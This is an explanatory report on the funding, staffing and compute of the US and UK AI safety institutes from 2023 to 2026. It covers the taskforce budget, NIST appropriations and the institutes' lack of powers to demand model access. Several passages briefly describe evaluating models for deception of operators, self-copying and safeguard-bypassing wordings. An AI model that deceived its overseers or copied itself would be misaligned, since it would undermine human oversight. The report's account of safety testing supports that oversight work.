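# Budgets and Staffing of the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, 2023 to 2025

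## What the two institutes were for, and how their resources are counted

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test the most advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute also began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does measurement science and helps industry write technical standards. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

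The UK institute also sits inside a larger organisation. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The two governments funded their institutes on very different scales. Britain's grew out of a taskforce with £100 million. The US institute started with no money of its own and later received up to $10 million a year. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the US figure is annual.

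### Testing models without the power to demand them

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, described a similar mix of testing, research and published guidance at a July 2024 event, transcribed by CSIS, a Washington think tank, as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The American mission has since changed. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with added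 duties to assess foreign rivals' systems and to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. To test whether one could help someone break into a company's network, for example, testers build a practice network with known weaknesses, connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, run it many times and record how far it gets. They compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts on the same task. Other testers may attack the model's safeguards, looking for wordings that get it to answer requests it should refuse. The British department planned early tests on misuse (cyber attacks, biology, chemistry), harms to society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

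Testing requires specialists because a poorly designed test can make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers set it up badly, and the department warned in 2023 that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do. The work takes engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, and biologists or security experts who can judge whether its answers would help an attacker. Some of the necessary knowledge is secret, which was one of the department's arguments for having a government do the work. Testing also requires compute, the specialised processing power that trains and runs models, because each test needs many runs and some tasks take hours.

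Neither institute is a regulator. The British department wrote that its institute would not certify systems as safe or be responsible for decisions to release them. Kelly called the US institute "not a regulatory organization". In 2026 both still depended on the consent of the companies whose models they tested. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed that June, asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected outside partners, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The order forbids interpreting this as a licensing requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

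The UK institute relies on developers' consent for access to new models, and it temporarily lost that access in the autumn of 2026. The White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A bigger budget would not have restored access any sooner. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that talks with the developers and the US government had secured the institute's access to models before release (Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers then proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign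 AI firms*). In November a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British law and policy (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), *Guardrails for growth*).

### How Britain counts its money

The British financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so 2024–25 ends in March 2025. Ministers often announce money as one sum for several years, as they did with the £100 million. Such an announcement does not set how much the body may spend by the end of the current financial year.

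The UK institute receives a yearly allocation from its parent department. The Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead in a Spending Review, Parliament approves each department's spending every year, and the department divides the money among its teams. The AI Security Institute now puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year. It also advertises an ability to "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, a word that leaves unclear how much of that money is its own.

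Actual spending, which the Treasury calls outturn, is known only after the year ends. It can fall well short of the allocation, especially in a young organisation. A team that plans in April for 50 researchers but has hired only 20 by December will not spend the money set aside for the other 30 salaries. A low outturn may therefore reflect slow hiring rather than a small budget, so the allocation is also needed to show what an institute could have spent. The UK institute's spending is also reported within its parent department's accounts, so outsiders depend on how much detail the department gives.

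### How a dollar reaches the US institute

The American fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 began in October 2023. Work on a budget starts more than a year before the fiscal year does. Gates and Szakal (2026) describe the process at their agency in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST includes money for the US institute in its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own request to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The president then sends Congress a budget, which is only a request that Congress may ignore.

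Congress establishes or continues an agency or programme through an authorization and funds it through an appropriation, as the Congressional Research Service primer *The Congressional Appropriations Process* explains. A bill that authorizes a sum for an institute therefore does not itself provide the money. An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which *The Appropriations Process*, also from the Congressional Research Service, defines as the legal power to commit public money.

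Congress gave the US institute "up to" $10 million, which sets a ceiling. The Antideficiency Act bars an agency from spending past such a cap, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations*. On its face the phrase sets no minimum, so NIST could give the institute less and put the rest into other laboratory work. As a last step, the agency writes a spending plan that divides up what Congress has provided. Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan for fiscal 2026 as still under review within the executive branch in late March 2026, almost halfway through that fiscal year.

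When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, as it often does, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. These laws usually last weeks or months, though one can cover a full year, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. They work tolerably well for established programmes but do little for new ones, such as the US institute in November 2023, because those have no previous year's funding to continue.

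Gates and Szakal presented NIST's own figures, which vary considerably with the budget line and stage chosen. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and leaves out some smaller lines.

| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| Projects that members of Congress earmarked | 303.0 | 0 | 0 | 663.2 |
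| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 |

Congress funded fiscal 2025 with a full-year continuing resolution, which kept laboratory research at the 2024 amount and removed the earmarks. In 2026 NIST's total rose by about 60 percent, but the laboratories lost $13.3 million because nearly all the new money went to outside projects picked by members of Congress. The president had requested a deep cut to the laboratories that year, which Congress mostly refused, so quoting the request would overstate the cut. This summary has no separate line for the US institute. Its money is a small part of what NIST spends, so a change in NIST's total is a poor guide to the institute's budget.

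### £100 million against $10 million

The best-known figures for the two institutes are £100 million for the UK's, covering more than one year, and $10 million for the US's, covering one year. The British figure is ten times the American one, or more after converting pounds to dollars. If the British money had lasted exactly two years, the yearly gap would be half as wide. Neither figure shows actual spending, because the £100 million was an announced amount and the $10 million was a legal limit.

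It is better to compare annual budgets. The Associated Press did so in November 2026, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and put the US institute's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The two countries' financial years do not line up, however, because Britain's 2024–25 covers the second half of the American fiscal 2024 and the first half of fiscal 2025. This matters little when a budget is stable, but more when an institute is doubling in size, as a new one may.

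### Who counts as staff

The UK institute advertises more than 100 technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who build and run tests or do research. Its total staff is larger, but it doesn't say how many people work in its policy, operations and strategy teams. Comparing the technical figure with the US institute's total staff would therefore understate the difference in size between the institutes. Narayan's "more than 100 technical specialists" also counts only technical staff.

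A headcount counts each person once, while full-time equivalents are based on hours worked, so a part-time employee who works two days in five adds one to the headcount and 0.4 to the full-time equivalents. The difference matters for academics who also hold university posts. Chris Summerfield, a research director at the UK institute, also leads a laboratory at Oxford, and he adds one to the headcount however he divides his week.

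Some people who work for an institute are employed by someone else. A secondee comes on loan from another employer, such as a university, which may go on paying the salary. A contractor's fee counts towards an institute's spending, but the contractor may not be counted in its staff numbers. From early on, the US institute also relied on experts borrowed from other federal agencies. Kelly spoke in 2024 of drawing on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise, and on the departments of energy, health and homeland security for expertise on biological risks. The institute later brought such people together in a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

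If those agencies go on paying their own experts, as is usual for a taskforce, the US institute can call on more expertise than $10 million would buy. It is hard to say how much more, because an expert who joins a monthly meeting and one who spends half the week building tests both count as participants. The 280 consortium members that Kelly described in the same talk are companies, universities and other organisations that advise the institute, so they should not be counted as its staff.

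### Whose computers

Claims about compute need similar care because an institute can get it in three ways. It can own or rent processors and decide what runs on them. It can have priority on a shared machine, which moves its jobs up the queue. Or a developer can let it use a model and usually supply the computing power as well.

The UK institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers, and in a programme to build an even larger one. The £1.5 billion is the value of national facilities that many other researchers also use, not the institute's own money, so it should not be added to the £66 million. Priority access still helps the institute a good deal, because it can run large experiments without buying the hardware out of its own budget.

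The institute rightly lists its access to unreleased models separately. In pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model to the public, testers typically send their tasks over a network to a model running on the developer's hardware. They may need little compute of their own, but they need the developer's permission and see only as much of the model as the developer allows. Testers need no such agreement to study an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but if they want to run it themselves, they must find the processors to do so. The US institute's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which NIST announced, was of an open-weight model.

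## April 2023 to January 2024: Britain's £100 million and its first researchers

The British government announced £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, six months before it had an AI safety institute. A foundation model is an AI system trained on so much data that people can use it for many different tasks, and the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in this technology and its public services to adopt it. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models and in public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months.

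The plan also included safety, largely to win the public trust needed for wider adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the Taskforce would prioritise safe and reliable systems. But the government set aside no separate sum for safety and did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities in its announcement. A month later, when a member of Parliament asked what ministers were doing to support the development of large language models, the minister Paul Scully (2023) cited the £100 million in *Artificial Intelligence*. The roughly £900 million for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource was separate.

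### An investor as chair

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, who came from outside the civil service, to chair the Taskforce. He had founded Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The Taskforce's priorities changed with his appointment. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit in Britain later in the year.

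Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers also promised the Taskforce the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. This probably raised the Taskforce's standing more than its freedom to spend, because it remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and subject to the usual Treasury controls.

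Hogarth's contacts seem to have mattered more. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that Hogarth had built a powerful advisory board, through which the department got to know Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research. The board also included Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers there had been urging people they knew to join the Taskforce.

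Hogarth, an investor, also had financial interests in the industry. He was unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safer. Sarah Munby, DSIT's top civil servant, told a later session of the same Science, Innovation and Technology Committee inquiry that she had gone through his portfolio with him line by line. She said he would sell the holdings at their value when he was appointed, so he could not profit from the role. The department did not plan to publish a running list of the sales, and Rebecca Long Bailey, a committee member, objected that the public would have to take its word for it.

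### From one researcher to "150 years"

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. Hogarth gave these figures in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) on 7 September, the day the body took its new name. He wrote that after 11 weeks the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. The recruits included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, was to be research director while keeping his university post, and David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan the research programme. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, joined to lead the taskforce's civil servants.

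The Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023) followed on 30 October and put the total at 150 years. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she led work on how governments and companies should govern very advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, was working with the Taskforce on harms to society while remaining chief executive of her own organisation, Humane Intelligence.

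Total years of experience are a poor measure of a team's size, because 150 years could mean 30 people with five years each or 15 with ten. Neither report gives a headcount or explains whether a part-time professor counted in full. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers, so the team was probably smaller than that in October 2023. Munby's figure of about 120 people in December covered all of DSIT's dedicated AI teams, so it doesn't show how many worked on this one.

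Still, the team had clearly grown fast, and a lack of money had not held it back. The £100 million had been available since April, but in June the department still had one researcher. Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. He wrote that it could not match AI companies' pay and competed "on mission" instead. Mian said officials had worried that they might not attract the right people and were "pleasantly surprised". The offer was unusual at the time because Hogarth's team was the first inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

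### Contracts to fill the gaps

The team was too new to cover hacking, biology, deception and social harm by itself before the summit. Mian told MPs that the department relied on outside organisations for some of the technical expertise.

ARC Evals, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It now worked with the Taskforce on risks from AI just beyond the most advanced models of the day. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied how AI might change cyber attacks. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to help design tests of AI's social effects. RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety also took part.

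The Taskforce then signed contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, these covered how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and where existing safeguards were weak. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners. The last two were Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenMined, which builds software that lets outsiders study models and data under controlled access.

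Contracts let the Taskforce start work within weeks on subjects for which hiring might have taken months. They also left some of the know-how outside government, and Mian pointed out that several of the partners were themselves fairly small, which limited how much testing DSIT could buy at any price. The two progress reports do not include the value of the contracts. The institute kept buying specialist work after the summit. A procurement notice from DSIT (2024) covered "tool-enabled" biology evaluations, a term that usually means tests in which the model can use other software.

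### What the team showed at Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, less than five months after Hogarth's appointment. The team opened discussions among the delegates with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and the unpredictability of AI progress.

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, described one of them to MPs a week later. The researchers had varied the cues a model received about a person's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested that the person was working class. A test like this requires carefully matched prompts and ordinary access to a model, so a small team could realistically do it in a few months. Finding out whether an unreleased model could help someone plan a biological attack is much harder.

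Mian told the committee that much of the work had not been peer reviewed and that he would not call the institute fully operational. MPs asked to see the presentations, and in December Donelan offered them a private showing in the new year. She also said that the institute had evaluated some existing models but no next-generation models, because those were not ready.

Access to the companies' models was also incomplete. The three leading developers had promised it in June, but Clifford said in November that the detailed agreements were still under negotiation. The agreements had to cover commercial secrecy, intellectual property and security. One condition was that the companies would not log the testers' inputs or use them in later models. The government had not asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters), because it wanted to test each system in the form the public would use.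 At the summit, nine companies agreed that governments should test their next models before release, but Clifford acknowledged that any of them could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

Bletchley was therefore good evidence that the Taskforce could assemble a credible team quickly and get ministers and companies to pay attention. The team had not yet had the chance to test new models before release, so the summit was only weak evidence that it could do so.

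### How much of the £100 million was for safety

The Taskforce became the UK institute during the week of the summit and kept only part of its original brief. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that safety research and evaluations would go to the institute. The department would keep the policy functions of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. It did not state in the paper whether any of the £100 million stayed with those functions.

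This completed a change that began in June. In September a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament still described the £100 million as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", but also said the Taskforce's new name reflected its role in evaluating risk. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety during the year.

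Mian gave MPs the clearest account of which years the money covered. He said the institute had £100 million for "this financial year and the next", which means April 2023 to March 2025. He attributed the whole sum to the institute, which can't be quite right for the early months, when the Taskforce still had its wider brief. There is no official figure for what the Taskforce spent on other things.

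At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry on 28 November, Baroness Harding put the institute's budget at £100 million a year. Camrose replied that it was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, and £400 million in total. Six years at £65 million, from 2024–25 to 2029–30, come to £390 million, close to his total. If 2024–25 accounted for £65 million of Mian's £100 million, about £35 million was left for 2023–24. That split is an inference from Mian's and Camrose's evidence.

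Harding asked how much of the year's budget the institute had already spent. Camrose did not give a figure, but said the money would go mainly on people, both the institute's own staff and outside experts, and also on compute and a highly secure place to work. He offered to send a more detailed breakdown in writing, and Harding then asked for the split between people and computing costs.

The published accounts do not show how much the Taskforce or the institute spent. The spending summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) divides £13.1 billion among agencies and broad headings such as "Science and Research", with no line for either. The accompanying commentary explains only the larger gaps between budget and spending, the smallest of which is £11.4 million, so a £10 million underspend by the Taskforce could have gone unmentioned.

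The Taskforce may well have underspent. Thirty researchers at £200,000 each would cost £6 million for a full year, and it started the year with far fewer than 30. Contracts and computing would have added an unknown amount. The official sources support a figure of about £100 million set aside over two years, most of it for safety work by the end of 2023, but they do not show that the government spent that much on safety.

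### The pledge to 2030

In the founding paper, the government also promised the institute "a continuation of the Taskforce’s 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The money would come from the research and development budget, which ministers were raising to £20 billion a year.

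The government based its pledge on 2024–25, when the Taskforce expected to be much bigger than in its first year. This produced Camrose's figure of £65 million. Repeating the average of the first two years would have given the institute £50 million annually.

Mian said the aim was to create certainty about funding, which presumably helped with recruits who wondered whether the institute would outlast the summit. That certainty was limited, because DSIT had no settled budget beyond March 2025, when the Spending Review then in force ended, and Britain had to hold a general election by January 2025. A different government might have to keep the promise, and the condition about continued need allowed any government to end the funding. The yearly amount did survive, at least before inflation, as the £66 million that the institute now advertises is almost exactly what Camrose described.

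### "More than any other country"

In the founding paper, DSIT cited the £100 million as proof that Britain was providing "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Donelan made the same claim to MPs several times in December. Neither the paper nor her evidence included figures for other countries.

The claim was very probably true of government bodies set up to test advanced AI. The US institute had no appropriation when the White House announced it, and Donelan reported hearing in Brussels that the European Union's AI Office would need two to three years to become fully functional. Nobody else had a comparable organisation with a research team already at work.

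The claim is much harder to support for AI safety in general. The United States pays for a lot of AI research through its science and defence agencies, including work on making systems reliable and secure, and a fair comparison would have to decide how much of that to count. The British figure covered two years, and ministers had first announced the money for purposes well beyond safety. Much of it was still unspent when they made the comparison, since more than half was probably for a financial year that had not begun. Britain had promised more than anyone else to a dedicated safety body, but ministers made a broader claim about national spending that they never backed up.

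## November 2023 to mid-2024: the US institute starts without its own money

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and assigned NIST a long list of AI tasks. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, these included writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails, and starting an initiative to evaluate what AI systems can do. Within days, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would also lead a US AI Safety Institute.

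An executive order can give an agency new duties but no new money, and Congress had voted none for the order or the institute. Congress would have struggled to do so quickly, because fiscal 2024 had begun on 1 October without a finished budget and the White House had sent its 2024 request in the spring of 2023, before the institute existed. NIST was running on stopgap laws, the last of which kept the Commerce Department at its fiscal 2023 level until 22 March, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*. The institute therefore had to rely on whatever money NIST could spare for at least its first four months.

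### Twenty-eight posts

NIST already had a small AI programme to build on. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) put the agency's existing AI research, standards and testing at $35 million a year and 28 posts, about 1% of the posts in its main research account. The programme's best-known product was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Writing such a guide takes different skills from getting the best performance out of a new model in a hacking test, and NIST probably had few people who could do the latter.

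The agency did not say how many of the 28 worked on the institute. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, moved to the institute as chief technology officer in February 2024, when the administration also named Elizabeth Kelly as director. VentureBeat described these appointments as apparently the first major news about the institute since November, and could not establish where the money would come from.

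The British Taskforce had filled its gaps by paying outside specialists. NIST also planned research grants, including a partnership with RAND, which was already working with the British. In mid-December, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had not been open about the grants and had not announced a competition for them. They also criticised AI safety research itself, calling its findings "often self-referential". The complaint about process was reasonable, since agencies normally award research money through open competition. But a competition takes time, and NIST was already working to the order's deadlines.

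### The consortium as a substitute for staff

NIST relied heavily on volunteers instead. In November it invited outside organisations to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including large companies, start-ups, universities, campaign groups, and state and local governments. Members were to contribute expertise in subjects such as red-teaming and data documentation. The membership fee was $1,000 a year. If every member paid, 200 members would bring in $200,000 a year, roughly what NIST pays for one senior computer scientist, including benefits. NIST benefited mainly from the work of the members' staff, whose salaries the members paid.

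This arrangement works well for writing guidelines, because NIST's staff can draft a document, members can try it out on real systems, and companies are more likely to follow advice they helped write. It works much less well for testing unreleased models. A developer is unlikely to show a secret model to 200 organisations, some of them competitors, and NIST could not order a member's biologist to spend a month on tests. Several members also built the kind of systems the institute was meant to test, so NIST was asking the industry to help design tests of its own products.

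The consortium also cost money to run. NIST staff had to organise the working groups, read the contributions and settle disagreements, and the senators who later sought money for the institute listed supporting the consortium as one of the uses for that money.

### "An unfunded mandate"

Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked with the British Taskforce the previous autumn, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that the institute was "an unfunded mandate via the executive order". She did not blame the White House, because she thought almost any AI bill would fail in such a divided Congress. She also put Britain's funding at $100 million over ten years, but Emran Mian had told MPs that the £100 million covered two years.

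In the same interview Chowdhury said she "loves" that the institute was part of NIST, whose staff she called "the adults in the room". Most are career civil servants, so she expected their work to depend less on who held power. In April 2024 more than 80 companies and groups, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, also endorsed NIST in a letter to Senate leaders (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). They called it a trusted and impartial developer of standards and argued that its skill in measurement suited it to AI. David Robusto, in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, added that NIST had excellent relationships with industry. The policy writer Dean Ball told Bloomberg Government that the agency had plenty of fans in both parties (*Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers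 Braces for Trump*).

The ties to industry were probably the most useful of these advantages. The institute could not demand access to models, so it needed companies to trust it, and many of them had worked with NIST for years. NIST's laboratories helped less in the short run, because most of them measure physical things such as time, materials and the spread of fire. NIST's neutrality also had limits. Kelly came to the institute from the White House, where she had been a driving force behind the executive order, and the next administration changed the institute's name and mission.

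None of this resolves the complaint about money, and few of NIST's admirers thought it did. Chowdhury admired the agency but shared the complaint, and the 80 organisations praised it in a letter asking Congress to fund it.

### Ten million dollars from NIST's own laboratories

Four senators made the first formal attempt to find the institute a budget. On 5 January 2024 the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department for $10 million. Their letter, which the U.S. Senate (2024) has posted online, listed what they understood NIST would do with it:

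- hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do
- speed up its work on testing environments
- help set up a joint research centre to improve methods of evaluation
- support the consortium

The sum was modest for a list this long. If NIST had divided it equally, a quarter would have gone to hiring, enough to pay about a dozen senior scientists.

Two days later congressional leaders reached an outline deal on the year's spending, Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* reported. The bill that followed in March included "up to" $10 million for the institute. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called it a "down payment" in the Senate Democrats' press release *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", without the words "up to", in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell,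 Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

The institute's money was to come from NIST's existing research budget, although both statements could give the impression that Congress had found new money. In a budget update that June, Christopher Szakal, the acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, said NIST would "reprogram" up to $10 million of its $857 million research budget, which means moving money from one purpose to another within the same account. Congress had just cut that budget by $33 million, so NIST's other research could have lost up to $43 million in total, or nearly 5 percent of the previous year's amount.

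So Chowdhury's description still largely fitted after March. The institute now had a budget, but NIST had to fund it from a shrinking total. The institute also had reason to worry about its standing inside the agency, because older laboratories might have expected to keep the money it received.

### The cut of more than 10 percent

The 80 organisations warned in April that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent. The total did fall by that much, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million, but it includes earmarks, which NIST passes on to outside organisations and can't spend on its own work. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary, which lists earmarks separately.

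| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| Repair and maintenance of buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | −91.8 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 |

More than half of the cut came from earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding fell by about 6 percent, and its research funding fell by just under 4 percent, before accounting for inflation or the $10 million for the institute.

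Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, told Congress in May that even the smaller cut had led to a hiring freeze, and that the agency had let go students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on standards for electric vehicles, medicine and biology. She also said that NIST was on course to meet all its deadlines under the executive order, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). NIST seems to have protected the AI work and made other programmes absorb much of the cut. Locascio said it would be "very, very tough" to continue this way without more money for the institute.

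### Leaking roofs and power failures

NIST's buildings were in poor condition long before anyone asked it to test AI. In February 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported corroded pipes and leaking ceilings at NIST's two campuses, in Maryland and Colorado. Repairs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the mid-2030s, according to Physics Today's *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*. The state of the buildings became part of the argument over AI in March 2024, when The Washington Post reported that the agency responsible for keeping AI safe had crumbling offices.

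In May 2024, NIST's director told Congress that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and that power failures at an electronics laboratory in Colorado had damaged equipment or forced long restarts (Locascio, 2024, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*). About 63 percent of NIST's research buildings did not meet federal standards. The Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024) put the labour that NIST lost to failing buildings at $242 million a year, about 24 times the most the AI Safety Institute could receive.

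Congress nevertheless cut the repair budget by a third in 2024. NIST expected to spend $54.6 million of the remaining $87.8 million on costs that recur every year. That left about $33 million for everything else, against a backlog of more than $1 billion.

The direct effect on AI testing was probably small. Testers need computers, fast networks and secure rooms, so leaks over laboratory instruments do not stop their work. NIST did want to modernise its computer networks, partly for AI, and planned to pay for this from the repair budget. The larger effect was that building repairs competed with AI work for money. For fiscal 2025 NIST asked for $311.5 million for its buildings, more than six times the increase it wanted for AI, and $178.3 million of that was to finish renovating a single radiation laboratory. Robusto warned that an agency without enough money for both would have to choose between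 its employees' safety and its research.

### The limits Congress had set itself

Congress was working under spending caps from the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which it had passed in June 2023 to end a dispute over the government's borrowing limit. The Act capped discretionary spending, which Congress votes on every year, for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Defence had one cap and all other discretionary spending had another, which could rise by only 1 percent in fiscal 2025.

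NIST competes for money under the second cap. The appropriations committees divide the permitted total among 12 bills. The bill that funds NIST, which came to $68.5 billion in 2024, also pays for the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Once the committees have fixed a bill's total, they can give one agency more only by giving another less. According to the American Institute of Physics' *FY2025 National Institute of Standards and Technology* budget tracker, the caps left room for increases at only a few science agencies in the second year.

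The caps help explain why Congress took the institute's $10 million from NIST's laboratories instead of adding it to the agency's budget, but not why the sum was so small. It was about one dollar in every 7,000 in the bill, and in the same year Congress raised the earmarks in NIST's research account from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. Members could have found more for the institute if enough of them had wanted to. The senators who wanted an institute had also asked for only $10 million, and the bill allowed up to that amount. Anthropic, the AI developer, had proposed $15 million for NIST's AI work in April 2023, before NIST had an institute to run.

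### What NIST asked for in fiscal 2025

The administration asked for much more money on 11 March 2024, just after Congress had settled the 2024 budget. Several different totals circulated, and NIST's submission is the best guide because it itemises the money.

NIST requested an increase of $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI, which would have brought its existing programme to $82.7 million and 72 posts. The new staff were to include 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists, on salaries of up to about $164,000. Pay and benefits accounted for only $5.7 million of the increase, partly because NIST assumed that it would take months to fill the posts. It allocated $27.5 million to grants and research contracts, so outsiders would have done much of the work even if NIST had received the full amount.

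With the increase, the agency aimed to use new testbeds to evaluate three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in 2025 and 12 in 2029, while without it, the agency would evaluate none on those testbeds. Agencies have an incentive to make the alternative look bad in a budget request, but the projection suggests that NIST did not expect to build the testbeds out of its existing budget.

The $47.7 million was for both the institute and a wider programme of AI research, standards and testing, and NIST did not divide the money between them. Locascio asked Congress for $50 million to cover both the executive order and the institute. But Department of Commerce officials wrote in a press release, *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission*, that the institute alone would receive $50 million. NIST's itemised increase is $2.3 million less than that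 figure, and none of these officials explained the difference.

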